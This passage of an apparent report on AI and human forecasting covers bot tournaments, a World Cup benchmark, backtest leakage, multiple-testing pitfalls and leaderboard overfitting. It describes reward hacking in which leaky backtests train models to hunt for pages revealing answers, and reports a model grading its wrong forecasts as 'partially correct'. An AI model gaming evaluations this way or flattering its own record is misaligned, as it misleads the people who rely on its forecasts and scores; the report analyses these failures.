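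Part of the bots' improvement came from better models, and part from what developers built around them. Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, which search for news and give a model a standard prompt. Its best one came second of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026, even though the models available to it had improved. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that good supporting software is worth about nine months of model progress. The benchmark gives developers repeated feedback through a main tournament every four months and a smaller one every two weeks, and they may change their bots as they go. The bots' improvement fits this report's thesis about feedback and retries, although the developers also had better models and other people's published designs.

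### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is open to both bots and the public. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI came third, behind two people, in the Spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) identifies the AI as the entry of Preseen, a company he works with. On 20 August, with the Summer Cup still under way, a bot was leading and bots held five of the top ten places. Metaculus (2026) lists the Fall Cup as running until 1 January 2027.

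A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because an AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville still calls the Cup results "more like exhibition results" than the results of stringent head-to-head contests.

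Fifty questions are too few to rank good forecasters reliably, and rankings in the Cup also depend on how many questions each entrant answers. One of Metaculus's simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in spring, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. Nearly everyone it beat had skipped many questions, which a bot doesn't need to do.

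### A football tournament and the betting market

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compared four AI models with a different human standard, the betting market. About a day before each of the 104 matches, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet of up to $100. The researchers removed the bookmakers' margin from the odds to turn them into probabilities.

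They added up the squared errors over the three possible results, so someone who gave each result one chance in three would score 0.667. (Lower is better on both measures below. *Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened.)

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | −18.1% |
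| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 0.814 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | +3.7% |

No model beat the market on Brier score, but Claude and Grok narrowly beat it on log loss. The top three are too close to separate. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by five percentage points, luck can easily shift the gap between their average Brier scores by 0.005 over 104 matches, about three times Claude's deficit.

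Ding and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly restating the market's odds. The models' probabilities for the first-listed team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, and all four had the same favourite in 92% of matches. Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts, but its probabilities still followed the market closely, perhaps because the football news it read contained much the same information that bettors use.

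The models differed far more in how they bet. Claude mentioned the market in every forecast, yet 58% of its bets went against the market's favourite, and it lost money overall. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any of the models made. But favourites did unusually well in this tournament, so the strategy might not have made money in another one.

After each match, the researchers gave each model the score and asked it to assess its forecast. Gemini described 86% of its wrong picks as wrong. ChatGPT did so for 36% of its wrong picks and described another 55% as "partially correct". Some of those "partially correct" ratings may be fair, because a probability forecast can be reasonable even if the favourite loses. But they also resemble the excuses of human forecasters who insist afterwards that they were almost right, and a forecaster who grades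 its results so generously is unlikely to learn much from feedback.

### Training on outcomes

Developers can train a model on questions that have already resolved, rather than rely on its own assessment of its forecasts. They can use the same kind of reinforcement learning that is used for mathematics problems. The model writes several forecasts for each question from the news available before it resolved, and the outcome determines the reward for each forecast. A question that took a year to resolve can therefore give feedback immediately. Ten thousand resolved questions would provide about as many rounds of feedback as a rain forecaster gets in her career.

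The reward has to be a proper score, such as one minus the Brier penalty, so that a forecaster gets the highest reward on average by reporting its actual probability estimate.

Even with a proper score, a single outcome is a very noisy teacher. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model writes two forecasts:

| | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
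|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Forecast of 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |

The overconfident forecast gets the better score seven times out of ten, and each time the training pushes the model in the wrong direction. Only the rarer, much larger penalties when that forecast is wrong correct this. After about 50 such questions, the honest forecast's expected lead is twice the typical effect of luck. More forecasts for the same question don't reduce this noise, because one outcome scores them all. Extra attempts at a hard mathematics problem may produce a correct answer to learn from, but a forecasting model mainly needs more questions.

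The public rankings don't clearly show how much this training adds in practice. In July, Torchcast held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. It combines commercial models with models it has trained itself, and it also uses software to gather evidence and generate different perspectives on each question. The ranking can't separate the contributions of these parts.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested two models whose developers had trained them to give calibrated probabilities. Forecasts were scored as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. When no model could look things up, these two scored close to 50 and the best general-purpose model scored 55.0. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, but it does show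 that such training doesn't guarantee useful forecasts.

### Backtests and leaked answers

Training on resolved questions and much of the testing depend on *backtests*, in which a forecaster answers questions about the past as if the outcomes were still unknown. Backtests make feedback fast, but they lose the main advantage of real forecasting because the answers already exist and may reach the forecaster.

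One question in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, dated 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will be above 0.6%. Suppose that the answer, published on 13 August, was yes, and that an AI agent is given the question in October. The agent searches for articles from before July and finds one dated 20 June. The article doesn't reveal the answer, but the website has since added a list of its latest stories beside it, including one headlined "Growth beats expectations in second quarter". The agent would have said 40% without that headline but now says 98%, which cuts its Brier penalty from 0.36 to 0.0004 and makes it look like a very good economic forecaster.

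A few such leaks can distort a ranking. The five leading models in the benchmark scored between 57 and 58 on the index. If an agent with a score of 58 had seen the answers to one question in twenty, it would have scored about 59 and moved clearly ahead. Leaks are worse in training, because the rewards train the model to look for pages that give away the answer, which doesn't help it forecast real future events. This is a form of reward hacking that can occur even when the scoring rule is sound, because the fault lies in the evidence.

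Answers can leak in less obvious ways:

- A model may have learned what happened during training. For this reason, Wang and colleagues chose a date after the pretraining cutoffs of all the models they evaluated. The low scores without search suggest that none of the models knew the outcomes.
- A present-day search engine may rank a page highly because of something that happened later. A once-obscure article about a small bank will be easier to find after the bank collapses, so even its position in the results is a clue.
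- People may choose the questions after the fact. If they write them from news reports of what happened, the list will favour events that did happen.
- A filter that knows the answer can also distort the evidence. In one earlier system, the filter withheld an article predicting an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction was correct. A real forecaster could have read it.

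To reduce these problems, Wang and colleagues combined filtered web search with an archive of about 20 million news pages, all captured before 1 July. An AI reviewer that saw neither the question nor its answer checked each web page for later information and withheld 16% of some 300,000 pages. When the reviewer rechecked 3,087 pages with more effort, it found 14 it had let through that seemed to disclose later events. At that rate, an agent that read ten web pages per question would see at least one such page on roughly 5% of questions, though most of these pages would probably be unrelated to the answer. The filter seems good, but some leaks may remain. Some of the questions in this first version were also written with the outcomes visible.

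The backtest covered 287 questions and eight general-purpose models. Access to information raised every model's score, by 3.4 points on average. With it, the leading agents matched the prediction market on the 54 questions that had a market price, and the best three were slightly ahead. Models that read more pages tended to gain more from research (rank correlation 0.83), but a model's accuracy without research had little relation to its gain. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without tools, read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points.

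Superforecasters also spent a lot of time reading the news, so good forecasting by machines somewhat resembles good forecasting by people in this respect. Their failures look similar too. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than someone who always said 50%. They trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

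A backtest can give fast feedback only on some forecasts, because the outcome must be known today but too recent for the model to have learned it in training. For a recent model, that leaves a window of a few months, which is long enough to test forecasts about the next quarter's growth but not about housing in 2045. Each new generation of models also needs new questions, because the answers to the old ones can be in its training data.

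### From "expert or AI" to "checked or unchecked"

These results undermine the thesis's division between expert prediction and unverified AI-generated claims. A professional forecaster on Metaculus and a leading bot both have records that outsiders can inspect, on the same questions and under the same scoring rule. Knowing which of them is human now helps very little in deciding whose forecast of next quarter's economic growth to trust. Unscored pundits and unscored chatbots are more like each other than like either of these forecasters, because they have no such record.

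Feedback helped the bots' developers to some extent, but, as with the superforecasters, its clearest contribution was to identify who was good.

A forecasting record also applies only to the system that produced it. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems, so someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for a probability can't assume it is as accurate as Cassi. Success on questions that resolve within months doesn't necessarily carry over to other kinds, such as what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy, or how fast AI will progress. A superforecaster or an AI system with an excellent record on Metaculus could predict that the housing policy will succeed by 2045, but neither would have a record of forecasts like that one.

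## When do many tries create false evidence of skill?

A fraudster who knows nothing about shares picks one and writes to 1,024 people. He tells half of them that its price will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. A week later, he stops writing to the 512 people who got the wrong prediction, splits the rest in half, and does the same again. If he repeats this each week, after ten weeks one person will have received ten correct predictions in a row.

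*Opening Position* (1999), a column for traders, describes a shorter version that ends with 625 people who have seen five winning tips and no losing ones. The fraudster then offers them a $1,000 newsletter. In *Predictions About the Prediction Scam* (2008), Pun, Parsons and colleagues noted that this trick had not yet moved online, unlike many other old confidence tricks. The US securities regulator, the SEC, warns in its *Investor Alert* about newsletters that misrepresent their track records, but this fraudster doesn't need to forge anything because the winner's ten letters are genuine.

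The letters would be good evidence if he had written to only one person. Someone who guesses gets all ten predictions right once in 1,024 times, while someone who is right 70% of the time does so about 29 times as often. But someone who writes to 1,024 people can always produce a perfect set of letters, even if he knows nothing, so the set is no evidence of skill.

The same thing can happen without fraud, and the lucky tipster may well believe he has talent. If 1,024 tipsters each guess ten times, the coverage formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of them has a perfect record. With 5,000 tipsters, the chance is over 99%.

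A search for a proof also produces many failures and one success, but there the verifier checks the proof itself. A track record is a check on the person, and on average one guesser in 1,024 will get ten out of ten by luck. If skill is rare enough, most perfect records will belong to lucky guessers. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tipsters are right 70% of the time and the rest guess. On average, 0.28 skilled tipsters and 9.8 lucky ones will have perfect records, so only about 3% of perfect records will belong to skilled tipsters.

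### 527 forecasters and a price

By August 2026, ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, had so many entries that some were bound to look good by luck. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 of them on the benchmark's market questions. The analysis is a forum post, but its code and the forecasts are public, so anyone can rerun it.

These questions come with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Submitting that price unchanged takes no skill, so Dominus uses it as the baseline. On 11 August a forecaster who always did so would have scored 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's AI system 76.6. Both were more than 25 points above always saying 50%, but only about five or six points above copying the market price. Three-quarters of the 273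 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying.

ForecastBench also runs its own simple AI entries with and without the price. They typically scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would still have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged, which some models nearly did. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's organisers, who found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

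Dominus tested whether luck could explain each entry's difference from the market by repeatedly drawing random samples from the entry's questions and measuring how much its average score varied. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The correction matters because if all 527 entries were exactly as good as the market, a test that is wrong 2.5% of the time would show about 13 of them beating it. Most entries were clearly worse than the market, which left 90 that might have been as good. Luck alone would make about two of those 90 look better than the market. The two that did were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast.

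Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of announced discoveries that are false. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold. With 527 tests and a 5% limit, the threshold is 5% × 1/527 for the smallest, 5% × 2/527 for the second smallest, and so on. The method finds the largest *p*-value that is below its threshold and accepts it and all the smaller ones.

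| Entry | *p*-value | Threshold with 527 tests | Threshold with two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.017 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| Next best entry | 0.035 | 0.0003 | – |

The thresholds get easier to meet as the number of strong results grows. Among the entries that lost to the market, the 442nd had to meet a threshold of only 4.2% because so many others had clearly lost.

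Dominus also reports the uncorrected *p*-values of the top two entries, because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute had named Cassi's system in its July article, and Good Judgment had named the superforecasters in its reply. Testing only two entries, chosen beforehand, leaves two chances, rather than 527, to mistake luck for skill. Both entries pass the thresholds in the last column.

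That argument supports the superforecasters better than it supports Cassi. The institute recruited the superforecasters as its comparison group in 2024, before anyone knew how their questions would turn out. It named Cassi's system because it already had a high score, probably on many of the same questions that Dominus used in August. We can fairly pick out the lucky letter-reader after ten weeks and test the fraudster on the eleventh, but we can't count the first ten weeks as evidence. A clean test of Cassi would use only questions that resolved after the July article.

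The benchmark scores entries against the market price on the day forecasts are due, although Dominus writes that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were given. The due-date price is ten days newer than the one they were given and more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. An entry that copied the older price could therefore be among the 442, and the two best entries would probably beat the older price by more. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because entrants have tools, so they can presumably look it up.

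People can also choose when to make a comparison. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, according to Good Judgment, only one still did, because more questions had resolved. Anyone who checks a changing ranking every day and reports only the best result is also picking from many tries.

### Profits from trading

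Some AI forecasting companies cite profits instead of scores. In July 2026 one founder told Alexander his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another said his AI was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them both, though he acknowledged that the second result could be luck.

Luck is a poor explanation for the $2 million if only one person tried. If market prices are fair, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into that much. But if tens of thousands of people tried, one of them might succeed by luck, and that person's result would be the one people heard about. Knowing how the money was made would help distinguish luck from skill. Small profits on hundreds of separate bets would be strong evidence of skill, much stronger than winning a few all-or-nothing bets.

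A genuine past profit can be a poor guide to future profits. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the profit because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and competitors were arriving. The bot from his company, Preseen, also fell from third place in the spring Metaculus Cup to fortieth midway through the summer one.

The other company, FutureSearch, has published enough to check. FutureSearch (2026) reported these results on about 11 August 2026:

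| Portfolio | Money | Started | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Simulated | February 2026 | +49.8% |
| Kalshi, same strategy | Real | June 2026 | +5.9%, with no bets settled yet |
| Polymarket | Simulated | April 2026 | −19.6% |
| Shares in the S&P 500 | Simulated | August 2025 | +27.5% (the index gained 23.5%) |

A less candid company could have advertised the first row and left out the third. Even the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest win FutureSearch lists is a simulated profit of $26,609 from a bet against the favourite in Seoul's mayoral election. FutureSearch gave the bet a 13% chance of winning and made it because the market gave it about 10%. The favourite lost, and the bet paid ten times the stake. But FutureSearch's probability for that outcome was only 1.3 times the market's, which is very weak evidence that it knew more. Without this bet, its two simulated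 prediction-market portfolios would together have gained less than $4,000 on $200,000. A Brier score would have given FutureSearch only a tiny advantage for that forecast, so scores are a better measure of skill than profits.

The share portfolio bets on companies that look cheap and against companies that look expensive. Its *Sharpe ratio* is its average return divided by how much its returns fluctuate, so higher is better. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reported a ratio of 3.1 as of May 2026. By August the ratio had fallen to 1.45, slightly below the index's 1.51. The portfolio's *alpha*, its annual return beyond what market exposure would explain, had fallen from 21% to 10.9%.

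FutureSearch's volatility figures imply that luck alone would typically move one year's alpha by about 13 percentage points. A portfolio chosen without skill would therefore do at least this well about one year in five. If a company ran three such portfolios, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one would do this well. The simulated results also leave out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares for short sales.

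To judge a trading profit, an outsider would need to know:

- every account and strategy the company has run, including those it has closed;
- when each one started, and whether the company chose the reporting date after seeing the results;
- the time, price and size of every bet, and whether the money was real;
- fees and other costs, and any money added later;
- how the profit was spread across bets.

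FutureSearch discloses much of this. FutureSearch (2026) lists its ranks in eleven consecutive two-week Metaculus contests, which range from first to seventeenth. It came first three times and could have accurately advertised only those three results. The team behind a system called AIA Forecaster was also open about the limits of its evidence. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the team stated that its live test on 64 markets was too small to show whether the system differed from the market consensus.

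But even if every company were completely honest, someone who hears only from the successful ones could still mistake luck for skill. Founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about them at a conference.

### Overfitted investment backtests

Live trading is slow, so investors often test a rule on past prices. Leaked information can spoil such a backtest, but so can selection alone. A computer can try a thousand trading rules on the same five years of prices in an afternoon, and the researcher can then report the best one.

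Suppose that none of the rules has any value and that their results are independent. Over five years, luck gives each rule a Sharpe ratio that typically differs from zero by about 0.45 (one divided by the square root of five). The best of them will look much better:

| Rules tried | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Sharpe ratio of the best rule | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Investors who put money into the best of the thousand rules should expect a Sharpe ratio of zero from then on. The rule was chosen by *overfitting*, which means it fits chance patterns in the data used to choose it. More data would help only slowly. It would take about 42 years of prices to bring the best Sharpe ratio expected by chance among the thousand down to 0.5, and a rule that worked 42 years ago may not work now.

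*Profitability of machine learning models in forecasting the S&P* (2026) reports that, before trading costs, the best models earned up to 24% a year more than expected in 1970–1987 but only 9% in 1988–2024. The paper attributes the fall to markets adapting, as traders discover patterns and compete the profits away. Selection may also have contributed, since both figures describe the best of several models. The earlier period was half as long, so luck would inflate its best result about 1.4 times as much. That could explain some of the fall but probably not most of it. The paper also warns that the models might perform differently in real time.

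### Wearing out a test

To try to prevent overfitting, machine-learning researchers build a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest, called the *holdout set*. This works the first time, but Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that an analyst who keeps reusing the same holdout set can overfit to it.

One simulation used 20,000 imaginary cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than chance, or 50%. Half of the cases formed the holdout set. A simulated analyst searched the other half for attributes that happened to correlate with the label, kept those that correlated the same way in the holdout set, and combined the strongest 500 into a model. The model was right on over 63% of the holdout cases but only 50% of new cases.

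Each check of an attribute against the holdout set gave the analyst information about that particular set, so a procedure that looks careful let 500 small chance effects add up to a large one. Ordinary corrections for multiple testing don't cover this case because they assume that the list of tests was fixed in advance, whereas the analyst chose what to test next after seeing earlier results.

Public leaderboards have the same weakness. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning contests like those hosted by Kaggle. An entrant submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and then submits the majority answer from those lists for each question. If the public score uses 4,000 answers, 400 random submissions are enough to reach about 57%. The entrant's answers to any other questions are still no better than coin flips.

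Few honest entrants do anything like this. Blum and Hardt studied a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams and found little overfitting. They suggest that a test stays much more reliable when people only check whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best than when they exploit every small change in the score.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

A larger dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Each model gets a score based on these votes, and in 2025 a model with a 100-point lead would have won about 64% of votes against its rival. AI companies advertise high rankings on the site, which let them test unreleased models privately.

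Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models. A company could publish the best variant's score and never reveal the others. To see how much a company could gain by luck this way, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

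Arena, which runs the site, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes only its best result. Arena also denied favouring large companies and said any developer could test several variants.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures can't both be right for the same set-up. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

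The margins of error suggest a figure in between. Each identical copy's score had a margin of about 21 points, which means a typical error of about 11. If a company tested 27 equally good models with that much noise, the best would score about 22 points too high on average. With more votes per model, the noise shrinks and Arena's figure becomes plausible. Real variants also differ in quality, and choosing the best of those is a real improvement, at least in the eyes of Arena's voters. But a competitor who tests only one version doesn't get that chance. (Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.)

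### What the remedies cost

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. As of April 2026 it had done neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows several variants and gives their results only to the developer. It relies on new votes to correct lucky scores, and marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the public release. If a lucky variant starts with 20 extra points from 2,000 votes, 2,000 new votes will reduce the excess to about 10 points, and 18,000 new votes will reduce it to about 2. This reduces the effect of luck without anyone having to count the failed variants, but it takes time and many volunteers, and the model may get its best publicity in the first week.

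Registering predictions in advance prevents people from choosing them after the event. FutureSearch's share portfolio has this advantage over a backtest, because the company made its forecasts on 5 August 2025 and began selling them to the public three days later. But registration alone wouldn't stop the letter-writing fraudster. He could deposit 1,024 sealed envelopes with a lawyer, each containing a different sequence of ten predictions, and open only the one that proved correct. A register therefore has to show how many predictions each person made as well as when. Registration also has drawbacks for honest people. Traders who publish their positions make it easier for others to copy them, and a researcher who notices an unexpected pattern has to collect new data before treating it as confirmed.

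Disclosing the number of attempts lets readers correct for them, but people have to agree on what counts as an attempt. A thousand versions of a trading rule that differ only in the third decimal place are hardly a thousand independent tries, and a bot with reworded instructions may or may not count as a new forecaster. A strict correction also makes real skill harder to prove. A forecaster with an edge of 0.01 in Brier score needs about 385 questions to have a 50% chance of passing an ordinary significance test. If she is one of 527 people tested and the correction is meant to prevent even one false winner, she needs about 1,500 questions for the same chance.

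Organisers can instead limit what entrants learn from each submission. Kaggle restricts how often entrants can submit and bases the final ranking on answers that never affected the public score. Blum and Hardt's method releases a new score only when an entry beats the same team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The error in the leaderboard then grows extremely slowly with the number of submissions. With a similar method by Dwork and colleagues for the holdout set, the analyst usually learns only that a result holds up. The method adds random noise to its other outputs and stops after a fixed number of results fail to hold up.

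All these limits reduce the feedback developers need to improve. A test becomes less useful as evidence when a developer learns a lot from it, so practice and test questions have to be separate. Forecasting contests can manage this more easily than most, because new events provide new questions every week, though everyone still has to wait for the answers.

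## What can be done with predictions that will not be checked soon?

Forecasting contests never run out of questions, because elections, football matches and interest rate decisions keep happening. Governments and charities often need predictions whose answers come too late to be useful or never come. These predictions fall into four cases, each lacking a different part of the feedback that a rain forecaster gets.

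*Outcomes decades away* eventually produce feedback. Someone can score the housing forecast in 2045, but by then its author may have retired, and the score can't improve any decision made before then.

An event that can happen at most once, such as human extinction, has no frequency to compare with a stated probability. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and another gives it 5%. Nobody would be left to compare their forecasts after an extinction, and survival would be almost no evidence for either forecaster over the other, because the first gave it a 99% chance and the second gave it 95%.

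A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs. If economists predict what will happen should parliament reject a budget, and parliament passes it, the prediction is void, and prediction markets have to refund any bets on it. Forecasts about rejected policies therefore go unscored, much as an employer never sees how the applicants she turned down would have worked out.

*Causal claims* compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If a city adopts the housing policy and rents fall, there is still no way to observe what rents would have been without the policy.

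### Why a correct conditional forecast can mislead

Asking for two conditional forecasts and subtracting one from the other does not isolate a causal effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

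Suppose that a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, and that a mandate would prevent a fifth of the deaths in either:

| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government mandates masks | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 400,000 | 80,000 |

If the forecaster learns only that there will be a mask mandate, she should think a severe wave 80% likely and expect 336,000 deaths. If she learns only that there won't be one, she should expect 180,000. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that the mandate causes 156,000 deaths.

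Karger and his colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Then the mandate is no longer a clue to how bad the wave is. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* similarly limits the question to choices that one person will make soon and can't easily reverse, where the forecaster has the full context. A forecaster who already knows everything the decision-maker knows learns nothing new about the world from the choice.

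Better wording makes the question causal, but the outcome is still missing. AI systems that match top humans on ordinary questions may also do worse on conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems were significantly worse at them, and experts he spoke to in 2026 still thought AI systems were worse at them than the best superforecasters. One proposed remedy is for an AI to forecast many combinations of circumstances, such as wars and earlier recessions, and compare cases that differ only in the policy. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

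### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If people who forecast well on questions that can be checked soon also forecast well on those that can't, their short-term record could replace the missing feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to test this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. Its questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

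*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a policy analysis that draws on the forecasts, describes how they were made. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed groups, where the two sides debated before forecasting again. Most spent dozens of hours on it. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

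By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts made them much more accurate, though the medians still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

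Both groups were badly wrong about AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

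All four events depend on how fast language models improved, so they aren't independent. If they were, the results together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than that.

Outside AI, the experts' expectation of rapid change made their predictions less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, but the experts overestimated by more. Perhaps the experts had no special insight into AI and simply expected technology in general to move faster.

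The institute then compared people's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either side's view of extinction. This doesn't show that short-term skill fails to carry over to long-term forecasts, since nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right. The participants' scores were also so similar that 38 questions may not have been enough to distinguish skill from luck.

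### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

The XPT results fit a longer record of forecasters underestimating AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, one that began in 2021 and a follow-up for 2023, in which forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks. Their predictions were too low both times. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Alexander adds that in summer 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI did solve one that year, the Riemann hypothesis, though a forecasting question that required the official prize to be awarded would still be open.

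A list of failed forecasts can mislead in the same way as a list of successful funds, because whoever compiles it may leave out the forecasts that came true. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* avoids this by reporting every question in a survey of 421 people, who made predictions for the end of 2025:

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
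|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
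| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two medians were almost exactly right and two were too high. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in four areas. It did so in three, and the median respondent had put the chances at 60%, 30% and 65%. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. The fourth forecast, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

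These respondents weren't typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were also forecasting only a year ahead. They still put revenue at about half the true figure, though people with such views might be expected to guess too high. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded a much earlier survey, in which AI experts had predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judged their predictions "just right" on the whole. So underestimates are common, especially for benchmarks several years ahead, but they aren't universal. Adding a fixed correction to every AI forecast would have worsened the ones for SWE-Bench and public concern.

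### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Very few people have scored forecasts over decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old predictions are often too vague to check. The relevant statistics may also no longer be collected. Some predictions are clear enough to check, such as one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

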